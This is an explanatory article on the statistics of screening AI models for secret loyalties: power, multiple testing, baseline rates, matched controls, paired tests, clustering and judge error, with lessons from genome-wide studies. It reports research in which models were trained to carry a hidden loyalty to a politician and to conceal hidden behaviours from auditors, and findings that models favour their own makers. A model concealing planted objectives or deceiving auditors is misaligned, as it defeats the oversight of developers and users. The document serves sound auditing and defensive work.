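# Statistical power and multiple testing when screening AI models for many hidden objectives

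## What a screen for hidden loyalties tests, and why false alarms pile up

A hidden objective is a goal that an AI model pursues without disclosing it to its developers, operators or users. A secret loyalty is a hidden objective that someone put there on purpose and that advances a particular actor's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls that actor the principal, and its examples include an adversary nation-state and an executive at an AI company.

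An auditor may suspect that a model has a secret loyalty without knowing to whom. In a screen, the auditor lists candidate principals (states, companies, politicians, executives), tests the model on each name and looks for names it favours. The main difficulty is that a test that rarely gives a false alarm on one candidate will give many over a list of several hundred, and these can easily outnumber the one true finding.

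A screen detects that a model favours someone or something, whatever the cause. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A screen with that individual on its list might well have flagged the model, but the auditor would still have had to find out whether anyone intended the behaviour.

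### What the auditor measures

Asking the model outright is the easiest test to run, but a poor one. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours (secret geopolitical loyalties among them) and trained not to admit to it when questioned. An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its runs. The most useful extra tool raised that to 58.0%. A screen also needs a measure of how often the agent would accuse a clean model. These results don't provide one, because every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent could submit ten guesses per run, of which only one had to be right.

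To measure both kinds of error, the auditor counts trajectories. A trajectory is one complete test conversation or agent run, scored as favouring the candidate or not. Software now produces trajectories in bulk. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one AI model as the auditor and another as the judge. The auditor model starts from short written instructions and plays out a scenario with the audited model. According to Anthropic's description, the auditor model can send messages, invent tools and simulate their results, or roll the conversation back and try a different approach. The judge model then scores the transcript.

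The favouring rate is the share of trajectories that favour a candidate. It means little without a baseline rate, the rate expected for a candidate to whom the model has no loyalty. Sheshadri and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they checked their own models. They ran 50 scenarios per model, had a judge score each response from 0 to 10, and compared the share of scores of 5 or more with the share for the same model without the extra training.

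A loyalty may show only under an activation condition, such as when the user holds a certain political view. The auditor then has to get both the candidate and the condition right. A cell is one combination of candidate and activation condition, tested with its own set of trajectories.

### Testing one candidate

One candidate for a hidden loyalty might be a mining company. A model with no loyalty to the company will still favour it sometimes, because some scenarios make the company's side look reasonable or because the judge misreads a reply. If this happens in 5% of trajectories, the null hypothesis is that the model favours the company in at most 5% of trajectories. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines model behaviours in general this way. One of its null hypotheses is that a model asked to summarise a famous novel exceeds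 100 words in at most 20% of its responses.

The auditor runs 27 trajectories. If the favouring rate is 5%, the average count of favouring trajectories is 1.35. The chance of none is 25%, of exactly one 36%, of two 24% and of three 11%. The remaining 4.4% is the chance of four or more, so it is also the probability of a false alarm if the auditor decides in advance to flag the company at four or more.

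Now suppose that the model is loyal to the company and favours it in 20% of trajectories. The average count rises to 5.4, and the probability of four or more rises to 82%. This is the power of the test, the probability that it flags a candidate to whom the model really is loyal. Both figures come from the binomial distribution:

P(flag) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀³ C(27, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁷⁻ᵏ

where C(27, k) is the number of ways to choose k trajectories out of 27, and p is 0.05 for an innocent candidate and 0.20 for the real one. The formula assumes that the trajectories are independent of one another.

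The auditor can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold. Flagging at five or more cuts the false-alarm probability to 1.0% and the power to 65%. Flagging at three or more raises the power to 93% but produces a false alarm in 15% of tests on innocent candidates. To improve both, the auditor needs more trajectories or better ones.

The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a count at least as high as the one observed. If the judge marks six of the 27 trajectories as favouring the company, the p-value is 0.2%. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) distinguish the p-value from the cut-off. The auditor fixes the cut-off before seeing any data, but calculates the p-value from the data. They also stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation, not only the null hypothesis. If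 the true baseline rate for the mining company were 20% rather than the 5% the auditor assumed, six favouring trajectories would be ordinary, and the small p-value would reflect the auditor's mistake.

The p-value is also not the probability that the candidate is innocent, because its calculation assumes innocence. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (2026), a systematic review of 55 studies, reports that this misinterpretation and related fallacies persist even among people with advanced statistical training. The mistake is especially serious in a screen, as the figures for 500 candidates will show.

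### An audit with a known answer

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) is the closest thing to a trial run of such a screen. The researchers gave models a secret loyalty to one politician, then pretended to know less than they did when auditing them. The models were 1.5-billion, 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a family of language models that anyone can download.

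The three models encouraged users who held extreme views and wanted to act on them to the politician's advantage, and otherwise behaved as ordinary assistants. On 200 test conversations that met this activation condition, each model showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. The rate was at most 2.5% when the condition was absent and at most 1% when a different politician was substituted. An auditor who already had conversations that met the condition would need only a handful of them to detect the loyalty.

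Auditors do not know in advance which conversations will reveal a hidden loyalty, so Lamerton and Roger defined five levels of auditor knowledge, from knowing only that models can have hidden objectives to knowing the principal and activation condition in full. At each level they tried five static techniques, which use prewritten prompts: questioning the model directly, writing the opening of its answer, writing the opening of a supposedly private scratchpad, having it continue a plain text outside the chat format, and having it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. Each technique used ten prompts, sampled three times each, for 30 completions per model and level. A completion counted as a detection if the model admitted to the loyalty or displayed it. Every figure below pools the five techniques, for a total of 150 completions per model and level.

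| What the auditor knew | 1.5B model | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The activation condition, but not the principal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The principal, but not the activation condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The static techniques found nothing without the name, even when the auditor knew the activation condition (the exact circumstances in which the loyalty would show), and detection was possible but weak with it. When the auditor didn't know the activation condition, the best result came from directly questioning the 7B model, which succeeded in 5 of 30 completions. Across four other variants of the 7B model, the detection rate was zero without the name and between 0% and 6.7% with it.

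A result of 0 in 30 has a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that the data do not contradict) that extends up to 11%, so a test of one technique on one model could miss a modest effect. For 0 in 150, the upper end is about 2%. Lamerton and Roger list small samples among the limitations of their work.

They also ran Petri, with 20 audits for each model and level. Unless the auditor knew both the principal and the activation condition, Petri's scores for the loyal models were largely indistinguishable from its scores for the untrained originals. When the auditor knew both, the researchers read the transcripts themselves and found the loyalty in 40% of audits of the 1.5B model, 50% for the 7B model and 40% for the 32B model. But the untrained 1.5B model, which had no loyalty, produced loyal-looking output in 70% of its audits, a higher rate than the loyal version's 40%.

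That result matters more for a screen than any of the detection rates. A model that helps almost anyone with an extreme request will also help this politician's supporters. The static techniques gave 0% on all the untrained models after manual checking. The baseline rate therefore depends heavily on the kind of test, and an auditor cannot apply one test's rate to another.

One remedy is to repeat the same test with other names. Lamerton and Roger did this for the static audit of the 7B model at full knowledge, replacing the real principal with each of four other politicians. The detection rate was 18% for the real principal (9 of 50 completions) and between 4% and 8% for the others (2 to 4 of 50). The difference is in the expected direction, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The interval for the real principal, 9.8% to 30.8%, overlaps the intervals for the alternatives, which reach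 as high as 18.8%. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.03 against the lowest-scoring alternative and about 0.12 against the highest. In the main audit, the same model at the same level of knowledge had yielded 13.3%.

Petri provided some independent support. When the auditor had full knowledge, three of Petri's four relevant scores separated the real principal from the four alternatives, with 20 audits per name. When the auditor knew the principal but not the activation condition, the scores did not meaningfully separate them.

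A loyalty can also extend to people other than the principal. One of the 7B variants was less selective than the main models and showed the behaviour in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians. It did so in 9 of 17 conversations about one politician and 0 of 11 about another, and the rates were highest for those who politically resembled the real principal. A screen may therefore flag someone similar to the principal instead of the principal.

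Some of the errors came from the judge. In the main test conversations, the judge model agreed with the researchers' own labels in 45 of 50 cases, and in all five disagreements it reported a loyalty that was not there. It did worse on the static audits, where manual review confirmed 71 of the 106 completions it flagged, a precision of 67%. This was partly because language models tend to invent secret loyalties when asked leading questions, a problem the judge's instructions warned about. The detection rates in the table exclude the false flags only because the researchers read every flagged completion, which would be much less feasible for a large screen.

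Inspecting the training data worked better than questioning the models. Even when planted conversations made up only about 3% of the data, one of the three transcripts that a monitoring model rated most concerning was planted. An auditor with access to the data should look there first. For the many auditors who will have only the model, Lamerton and Roger suggest a sweep that audits every combination of plausible principal and plausible activation condition and compares the rates. They add that a brute-force sweep would take too many runs even for a moderately broad list, because each combination needs perhaps 20 Petri runs of its own. The sweep's error rates are a second obstacle.

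### Testing five hundred candidates

Suppose an auditor screens a hypothetical list of 500 candidate principals, made up of states, companies and powerful individuals, and exactly one is real. The model favours the real principal in 20% of trajectories and each of the others in 5%. These illustrative rates are based on the comparison between the real politician (18%) and the four alternatives (4–8%). That comparison was optimistic because the auditor already knew the activation condition, so these rates are optimistic too.

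The auditor gives each of the 500 candidates the test described above, with 27 trajectories and a flag at four or more, so the whole screen takes 13,500 trajectories. The real principal has an 82% chance of being flagged. Each of the 499 innocent candidates has only a 4.4% chance, but the auditor can still expect about 22 false flags (499 × 0.044), alongside at most one true one.

When many tests are run at once, the expected number of false alarms is the number of true null hypotheses multiplied by the false-alarm probability of each test. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests at a 5% level, which produce three false positives on average when there is nothing to find. The chance of at least one false alarm also rises quickly with the number of tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*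 (2026) considers four language models compared in pairs, which requires six tests. Six independent tests at 5% would give a 26% chance of at least one false positive. In a simulation the figure was about 19%, because tests that share models are not independent. With 499 independent tests at 4.4%, the chance of no false alarms is about one in five billion.

Dependence between tests does not change the expected 22 false flags, but it can make the number vary more from screen to screen. If all candidates share the same scenarios, and one scenario happens to bring out favourable treatment of whoever appears in it, some screens will produce dozens of false flags and others only a few.

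If the auditor picks one name from the flagged list, the chance that it is the real principal is about 1 in 28. For a candidate who only just reached the threshold, with a count of exactly four, the chance is about 1%. Such a count is about five times as likely for the real principal as for an innocent candidate, but the innocent candidates outnumber the real one by 499 to 1. The count's p-value is 4.4%, which is commonly misread as a 96% probability that the model is loyal to that candidate.

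Starting with the candidates that have the highest counts does not solve the problem either, because on average about one innocent candidate will reach six or more by luck, while the real principal will do so only 46% of the time.

Activation conditions multiply the number of tests again. If the auditor does not know the condition and tries ten for each candidate, the screen has 5,000 cells. If the loyalty is visible in only one of them, the same threshold produces nearly 220 false flags on average.

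These figures are calculated, but AI agents that search for behaviours without statistical tests also report many false discoveries in practice. Madras and colleagues examined methods in which a language model probes another model and judges for itself what it has found, on tasks such as finding when an image model draws too many right-handed people. They tried to replicate each reported discovery with 100 fresh queries, and estimated that between 40% and 95% of the discoveries were false, depending on the method. The expected share in the 500-candidate screen is about 96%.

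Geneticists met the same problem earlier and on a larger scale, so their methods are a natural place to look for a remedy. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) compares people's DNA at a very large number of variants, places where genomes commonly differ, to find those associated with a disease. *15 years of genome-wide association studies and no signs of slowing down* (Loos, 2020) explains that researchers do this without a hypothesis about which variants matter, much as an auditor may have no principal in mind. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* (2007) puts the number of independent tests at 900,000 to 1,000,000 and warns that most results with a p-value below 0.05 may be false. At that cut-off, a million tests would yield about 50,000 false alarms. The real effects are also weaker than in the 500-candidate screen. According to *Unravelling the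 Genetics of Ischaemic Stroke* (2010), a typical variant multiplies the odds of disease by 1.1 to 1.3, whereas going from a 5% to a 20% favouring rate multiplies the odds by almost five. Geneticists responded by applying strict statistical correction, using samples of thousands of patients and replicating positive results. By 2010 they had found more than 600 new locations in the genome that contribute to common diseases.

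## Building a valid test for one candidate

Every correction for multiple testing uses the p-values of the single tests, so even a strict correction fails if those p-values are wrong. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of tests. For 500 candidates, a cut-off of 5% becomes 0.01%. With 27 trajectories per candidate and a baseline rate of 5%, an auditor would then flag only counts of eight or more. An innocent candidate reaches that count about once in 27,000 tests, so the expected number of false flags across the screen falls from 22 to 0.02.

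Now suppose that 50 of the innocent candidates are famous, and that the model favours each of them in 20% of trajectories only because of their fame. Each then has a 16% chance of reaching the threshold of eight, so the auditor can expect about eight false flags. A higher threshold would not help, because the model also favours the real principal in 20% of trajectories, and the principal's counts look just like theirs. More trajectories would make matters worse, since all 50 would eventually cross the threshold. *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing* (Efron, 2004) makes the general point that any multiple-testing procedure depends on correct p-values for the individual cases.

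When a screen's p-values are wrong, it is usually because the baseline rate is wrong, the trajectories are not independent, or the judge makes mistakes.

### Innocent reasons for favouring someone

A model can strongly prefer a brand just because it is well known. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same rating, price, number of reviews and description, so an impartial model would recommend the real brand about 10% of the time. The models recommended it in all 670 trials.

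The preference acted as a tie-breaker. When an invented brand had clearly better specifications, the models chose the real one in fewer than 5% of trials. A rating advantage of roughly 0.075 stars was enough for the invented brand to be chosen half the time. Across all the conditions Chu and Hou tested, the brand explained 1.2% of the variation in rankings, less than the product's position in the list (6.5%).

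The baseline rate therefore depends on how the auditor writes the scenarios. If the candidate and the alternatives are equally good, a model with no hidden loyalty will favour a famous candidate because of its fame. Fame is a much less likely explanation when the model recommends the candidate over a visibly better alternative. However, a mild loyalty might also act only as a tie-breaker, and scenarios with a visibly better alternative would miss it. Randomising the order of the options is easy and removes the effect of position.

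If an auditor leaves web search on, the test measures preferences that come from the web along with the model's own. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) compares the brands that AI search engines mention with search on and with search off, when the model relies only on its training. It also distinguishes a preference for brands with a large market share from the disadvantage of new brands that were absent from the model's training data.

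Fame also improves how models rate people. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models rated Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, most positively, followed by OpenAI's Sam Altman and then Anthropic's less well-known Dario Amodei. The models also preferred whichever company matched the identity they were assigned, so an auditor should keep the system prompt the same for all candidates. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) reports that models from different regions made different moral assessments of political figures, and that a single model's assessments changed with the language of the prompt, so a baseline rate from English conversations may be wrong for Arabic ones.

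### Choosing a control

The auditor can estimate the baseline rate from a matched control, which is a comparison actor or model as similar as possible to the one under test. There are four main options.

| Control | What it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Similar actors | Favour that comes from fame, sector or politics, if the match is good | The candidate may have an unusual reputation, or the loyalty may extend to the controls |
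| Other names in an identical scenario | Anything in the scenario that makes one side look reasonable | The names still differ in fame and reputation |
| An earlier checkpoint (saved copy) of the same model | Preferences that the model already had | Later training may add innocent preferences, and a loyalty older than the checkpoint cancels out |
| Other developers' models | Preferences that most models share | Developers' models differ from one another for many reasons |

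Social scientists have long studied discrimination by swapping names. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. Comparing the models' ratings of the original applications across groups could not separate bias from real differences between applicants, so the researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, changing only names, pronouns and similar clues. To check that the clues worked, they asked the models to identify each applicant's race and gender, and the answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time in most cases. The models rated women and minority applicants moderately higher. Other studies have found gaps in the opposite direction, and Gaebler and colleagues conclude that the results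 of an audit on one task may not apply to another.

A screen can copy this design, including the check that the swap worked. A low favouring rate is weak evidence if the model does not recognise an obscure company's name. The scenario also has to remain plausible after the swap, so the replacement names should come from similar actors. For example, a bank makes no sense in a dispute over a mining permit. Several replacements are better than one, because any single replacement may have an odd reputation.

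An earlier checkpoint is the closest match available because it shares the audited model's training data up to that point, but usually only the developer has one. It also needs as many trajectories as the audited model. One of Lamerton and Roger's untrained models looked loyal more often than its loyal version, and nobody could have guessed that rate in advance.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, used other developers' models as the control. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, with 25 prompt templates, and scored how favourable each answer was. Because some stories are worse than others and some models are gentler about every company, they tested whether models favoured their own maker after adjusting for both differences. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI did (p < 0.00001), but Finke and Casper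 found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 means entirely favourable to the maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else.

The effect also varies with the task. *Value Leakage* (2026) tagged different AI companies in an otherwise identical post and asked models how likely language models were to lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2% higher when the tag was Anthropic. GPT-5.5 did not favour OpenAI, and Gemini's answers moved against Google.

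Other developers' models are not neutral, though. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) compared 18 models from six developers on 18 kinds of behaviour, such as deference to authority. Of 230 comparisons between developers, 79 showed a statistically significant difference that was not trivially small. A more deferential comparison model will side more often with anyone the user praises.

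Combining controls removes such general tendencies:

excess = (candidate − similar actors, in the audited model) − (candidate − similar actors, in the comparison model)

Suppose the audited model favours the candidate in 20% of trajectories and similar actors in 8%, while the comparison model's rates are 13% and 7%. The gap is 12 percentage points for the audited model and 6 for the comparison model, so the excess is 6 points. The other half of the audited model's gap came from a reputation that both models had picked up. The excess is a less precise estimate than a single rate, with twice the standard error if the four rates are independent, similar in size and each from the same number of trajectories.

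### A paired test

The auditor can recover some of that precision by pairing. Suppose there are 60 scenarios, and the auditor runs each one twice, once with the candidate's name and once with a control's. The model favours the candidate in 12 scenarios (20%) and the control in three (5%). It favours both in two scenarios and neither in 47, and those 49 say nothing about the difference. In the remaining 11 it favours only the candidate ten times and only the control once. If the names made no difference, each of the 11 would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least this lopsided in the candidate's favour is

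p = [C(11, 10) + C(11, 11)] / 2¹¹ = 12 / 2048 ≈ 0.6%

This is the exact version of McNemar's test. If the auditor ignored the pairing and used Fisher's exact test to compare 12 of 60 with 3 of 60, the p-value would be 1.2%. Pairing helps when some scenarios lead the model to treat anyone favourably, because that variation cancels out. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends pairing for comparing two models on the same questions. In one example from the paper, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third.

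*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a more general test, which detects any change in a model's output. It samples many responses to an original prompt and an altered one, and measures how similar the responses are within and between the two sets. It then shuffles the responses between the sets to estimate how large a difference chance would produce. The same method can compare two models. It is less suited to screening, because changing a name in the prompt can change the wording of the response without any favouritism. It also had little power at strict thresholds. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected between 0% and 5% of real changes in the eight models tested.

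### Estimating the baseline from the screen itself

Geneticists faced the same baseline problem. In what they call population stratification, a study's patients come from one ancestral group more often than its healthy controls do, so variants common in that group appear linked to the disease. Devlin and Roeder (1999), in *Genomic Control for Association Studies*, argued that hidden family ties among the patients could matter even more. In one of their examples, a genetic correlation of just 0.001 among patients doubles the variance of the test statistic with 1,000 patients and 1,000 controls, and triples it with 2,000 of each. The distortion grows with sample size, as it does when an auditor using the wrong baseline rate collects more trajectories.

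Their remedy, genomic control, takes advantage of the large number of tests. Almost all variants have nothing to do with the disease, so the middle of the distribution of results shows how far the statistics are inflated. *Controlling bias and inflation in epigenome- and transcriptome-wide association studies* (2017) gives the formula for the inflation factor:

λ = median of the observed χ² statistics / 0.456

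The denominator of λ is the median χ² statistic that chance alone would produce. Researchers then divide every χ² statistic by λ, or every z-score (the distance from the expected value in standard errors) by √λ.

Devlin and Roeder simulated studies with 400 variants, ten of them truly linked to the disease. With a Bonferroni correction alone, the average number of false positives rose from 0.1 to 166 as relatedness increased. A Bayesian version of genomic control kept the average below 0.5 throughout, but it had less power. Under the worst conditions it found an average of 5.4 of the ten real variants, while the test without genomic control found all ten.

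λ transfers badly to a screen for several reasons, even though four hundred variants is close to the size of one. One reason is that the counts are small. With 27 trajectories and a baseline rate of 5%, a candidate's count is nearly always between 0 and 4, so the χ² statistic can take only a few values. If every candidate is null and the baseline rate is correct, λ comes out at about 0.72 rather than 1, and the next value it can take is 3.1. The auditor would need perhaps 200 trajectories per candidate before the median became informative. Even then, with 500 independent tests, λ has a standard error of about 0.1. *Exhaustive Genome-Wide Search for SNP-SNP Interactions Across 10 Human Diseases* (2016) reports inflated values between 1.08 and 1.30 for five conditions, and a screen could not reliably distinguish the lower of those from 1.

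A more basic problem is that λ applies the same correction to every candidate. *ETHNOPRED* (2013) describes this as a fundamental limitation in genetics, because some variants differ between populations much more than others. Fame also varies widely between candidates. If a tenth of them are famous enough to have extreme scores, λ rises only to about 1.3. Each z-score then shrinks by 12%, which is far too little for the famous candidates and needlessly reduces power for the rest. A high λ is also ambiguous, because it can come from many small real effects in a large study, according to *An Overview of Strategies for Detecting Genotype-Phenotype Associations Across Ancestrally Diverse Populations* (2021). In a screen, the equivalent would be a model with slight preferences about almost everybody.

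Efron's alternative, the empirical null, estimates both the centre and the width of the distribution. In theory, the z-scores of true null hypotheses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Efron examined 444 tests of whether particular HIV drugs caused mutations at particular sites in the virus. The central peak of the z-scores had a mean of −0.35 and a standard deviation of 1.20, with standard errors of 0.09 and 0.08. Real effects could not explain the extra width, because even if a tenth of the tests had real effects, these could widen the peak only to about 1.04. Unmeasured differences between patients were a more likely cause. At a z-score of −3, the estimated probability that a result was uninteresting was at most 10% under the theoretical null and 61% under the empirical one. Switching to the empirical null reduced the number of results below a 10% cut-off from 53 to 35, and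 in a second data set, on breast cancer, from 35 to none.

Efron recommends the method for more than 100 tests of which no more than about 10% are real, and the 500-candidate screen meets both conditions. But the method needs larger counts than 27 trajectories provide, and one peak cannot describe both famous and obscure candidates. The auditor could group candidates by fame, sector or country and fit a separate null to each group, but 500 candidates make only five groups of 100. A group's own null would also hide a loyalty to the entire group, such as every company from one country. Shuffling does not solve the problem. When Efron randomly re-paired the patients' drug records with their mutations, the resulting null was slightly narrower than the theoretical one and fit the data even worse, because shuffling removes the hidden differences between patients instead of measuring them.

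For a few hundred candidates, matched controls should therefore set the baseline rate. The empirical null is more useful as a check. If the peak of the candidates' scores is still much too wide after comparison with their controls, the matching has failed.

### Repeated samples from one prompt

Auditors often run the same prompt several times. If the prompt happens to make the candidate's side look good, all its samples will tend to favour the candidate, and the second and third add less information than new prompts would. The design effect measures the loss:

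design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of samples per prompt and ρ is the correlation between samples from the same prompt. Dividing the number of completions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent completions. Lamerton and Roger's static techniques used ten prompts with three samples each. ρ depends on the prompts, but if we assume it was 0.5, the design effect was 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 and the 30 completions were equivalent to 15 independent ones. The upper end of the 95% interval for a result of 0 in 30 then rises from 11% to 20%. The equivalent number would be 21 if ρ was 0.2 and ten if ρ was 1.

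The damage is greatest at strict thresholds. Suppose the 27 trajectories in the running example come from nine prompts with three samples each, and each prompt's favouring rate is drawn from a beta distribution that makes ρ equal to 0.5. The average rates are still 5% and 20%.

| | 27 separate prompts | Nine prompts, three samples each |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm probability, flag at four or more | 4.4% | 10.0% |
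| Power, flag at four or more | 82% | 72% |
| False-alarm probability, flag at eight or more | 0.004% | 0.33% |

False alarms roughly double at the lenient threshold but become 90 times as common at the Bonferroni threshold, because two or three unlucky prompts are enough to reach eight.

The clustered standard error, which Miller brought into language model evaluation from the social sciences, corrects for this. Scores from the same prompt form a cluster, and the formula adds the products of their deviations from the mean to the ordinary variance:

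SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all pairs of different scores in the same cluster, n is the total number of scores and s̄ is their mean. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 without the correction. On another reading test, the two standard errors differed by only 10%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, makes paired and clustered comparisons easier to run. But with only nine or ten prompts, the clustered standard error is unreliable, and writing more prompts is the better solution.

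Resampling is still worthwhile when new prompts are hard to produce. In Miller's example where ρ is 1/3, two samples per question cut the variance of the average score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of its output, is a poor way to reduce variance because it can change the behaviour under study. In one of Miller's examples, it also triples the variance between questions.

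Prompts can form clusters too. An auditor model may write 27 scenarios that are all variations on one idea. Gaebler and colleagues clustered their results by original application because all eight versions of each application shared the same career history. The intervals in *Value Leakage* reflect repeated runs of three paraphrases, so they do not account for the possibility that a fourth would have given a different answer. Bosnjakovic warns that the study's p-values are optimistic because each developer contributed several hundred scores but only three or four models. It is safest to cluster at the highest level that trajectories share. Results are also correlated across candidates tested on the same scenarios, which affects the choice of threshold for the whole screen.

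### Mistakes by the judge

A judge model makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the probability that it recognises a trajectory that really favours the candidate, and its specificity is the probability that it clears one that does not. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the rate that the auditor will observe:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

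If a judge catches every favouring trajectory but wrongly marks 5% of the others as favouring, an innocent candidate's measured rate rises from 5% to 9.75%, and the real principal's from 20% to 24%. The innocent candidate's rate nearly doubles because 95% of its trajectories are not favouring, and the judge's error applies to all of those. If the auditor still flags a candidate at four or more marked trajectories out of 27, the false-alarm probability for each innocent candidate rises from 4.4% to 27%, and the expected number of false flags among the 499 innocent candidates rises from 22 to 133.

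If the same judge scores the controls, the auditor will see the higher baseline rate and can raise the threshold to six. This makes the test valid again by bringing false alarms back to 4.2%, but power drops from 82% to 66% because the controls don't recover the lost information.

Comparing the candidate with a control restores validity only if the judge errs equally often on both. A judge that recognises a controversial politician may read loyalty into neutral replies. Lamerton and Roger's judge was least precise on conversations about the wrong politician. It reported 19 activations in 100 for one model, but they estimate the true figure was about 13. Replacing every name with a placeholder before the judge reads the transcript reduces this risk. Comparisons between models carry another risk, because a judge from the same family as the audited model may treat it differently from the comparison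 model. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than their quality justified, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low.

To estimate the true rate, the auditor can label a sample of trajectories by hand, use it to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and solve the equation:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

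For the real principal this gives (0.24 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 20%. The hand-labelled sample adds further uncertainty, which Lee and colleagues include in their confidence interval. If the auditor measures specificity on 100 innocent trajectories and the judge wrongly flags five, the standard error of that 5% is 2.2 percentage points, and almost all of it carries over to the corrected baseline rate. Running more trajectories without hand-labelling them does not reduce this error. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample, then labelling more of whichever kind of trajectory contributes most to the uncertainty. When the true rate is near 5%, innocent trajectories usually contribute most, and they will make up most of a random sample anyway.

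Labelling 100 trajectories for each of 500 candidates would mean reading 50,000 transcripts, so a screen has to share its labelled sample between candidates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that sharing a labelled sample across models needs justification, and recommends reporting how much the judge's accuracy differs between them. The same reasoning applies to candidates, so an auditor can label some trajectories from each type of candidate (famous and obscure, domestic and foreign) and check whether the judge's error rates agree. Reading only the flagged trajectories takes less work and catches false flags, but it doesn't find the ones the judge missed.

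Before the real screen, the auditor can also run the complete procedure on 100 actors that are about as famous as the candidates but that the model is very unlikely to be loyal to. A valid test with a false-alarm probability of 4.4% should flag four or five of them, and would flag ten or more only about 1% of the time. With the over-flagging judge and no correction, the test would flag 27 on average.

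## Choosing the threshold when there are hundreds of candidates

Once every candidate has a valid p-value, the auditor must decide how small a p-value has to be to count as a flag. For 500 candidates, a sensible starting point is the Bonferroni threshold of 10⁻⁴. Geneticists used the same method to set their threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, after laxer standards had produced many findings that did not hold up.

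### How genetics reached its threshold

Before they could scan whole genomes, geneticists usually tested a few variants in genes they already suspected. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (2002) counted more than 600 reported associations between common variants and diseases. Researchers had studied 166 of them at least three times, and only six of those had replicated consistently, which according to *Genetics in psychiatry* meant in at least 75% of follow-up studies. At least some of the other 160 were real. Well over half were found again at least once, and a later pooled analysis of 25 associations supported eight of them, with very modest effects.

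Risch and Merikangas had already proposed a much stricter standard in *The Future of Genetic Studies of Complex Human Diseases* (1996). They imagined testing every human gene, which would take a million tests assuming 100,000 genes, five variable sites per gene and two versions of each site. To have a 95% chance of no false positives, the study would need a threshold of 0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ for each test. They compared this with linkage analysis, an older method that looks for stretches of DNA that affected siblings share more often than chance predicts. A linkage scan with 500 markers needed a threshold of about 10⁻⁴ for the same protection. A screen of 500 candidates involves the same number of tests, so it needs the same threshold.

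The strict threshold was practical because the new test was much more sensitive. For a variant with a frequency of 50% that doubles the risk of disease, Risch and Merikangas calculated that linkage analysis needs 2,498 families with two affected siblings. Testing the variant directly needs 180 such families, even though the threshold is 2,000 times stricter.

The figure of a million tests was a guess, and they conceded that it was probably too high, because people inherit neighbouring variants together, so the tests overlap. Later estimates were still close to it. In *Estimation of the multiple testing burden for genomewide association studies*, Pe'er, Yelensky and colleagues (2008) estimated a million independent tests in Europeans and twice that in Africans. In *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008) estimated 693,138 for the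 white British population, which gives a threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. Dudbridge and Gusnanto knew of no association that had passed 5 × 10⁻⁸ and then proved false. But such a strict threshold also makes studies miss many real signals, as *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS* points out.

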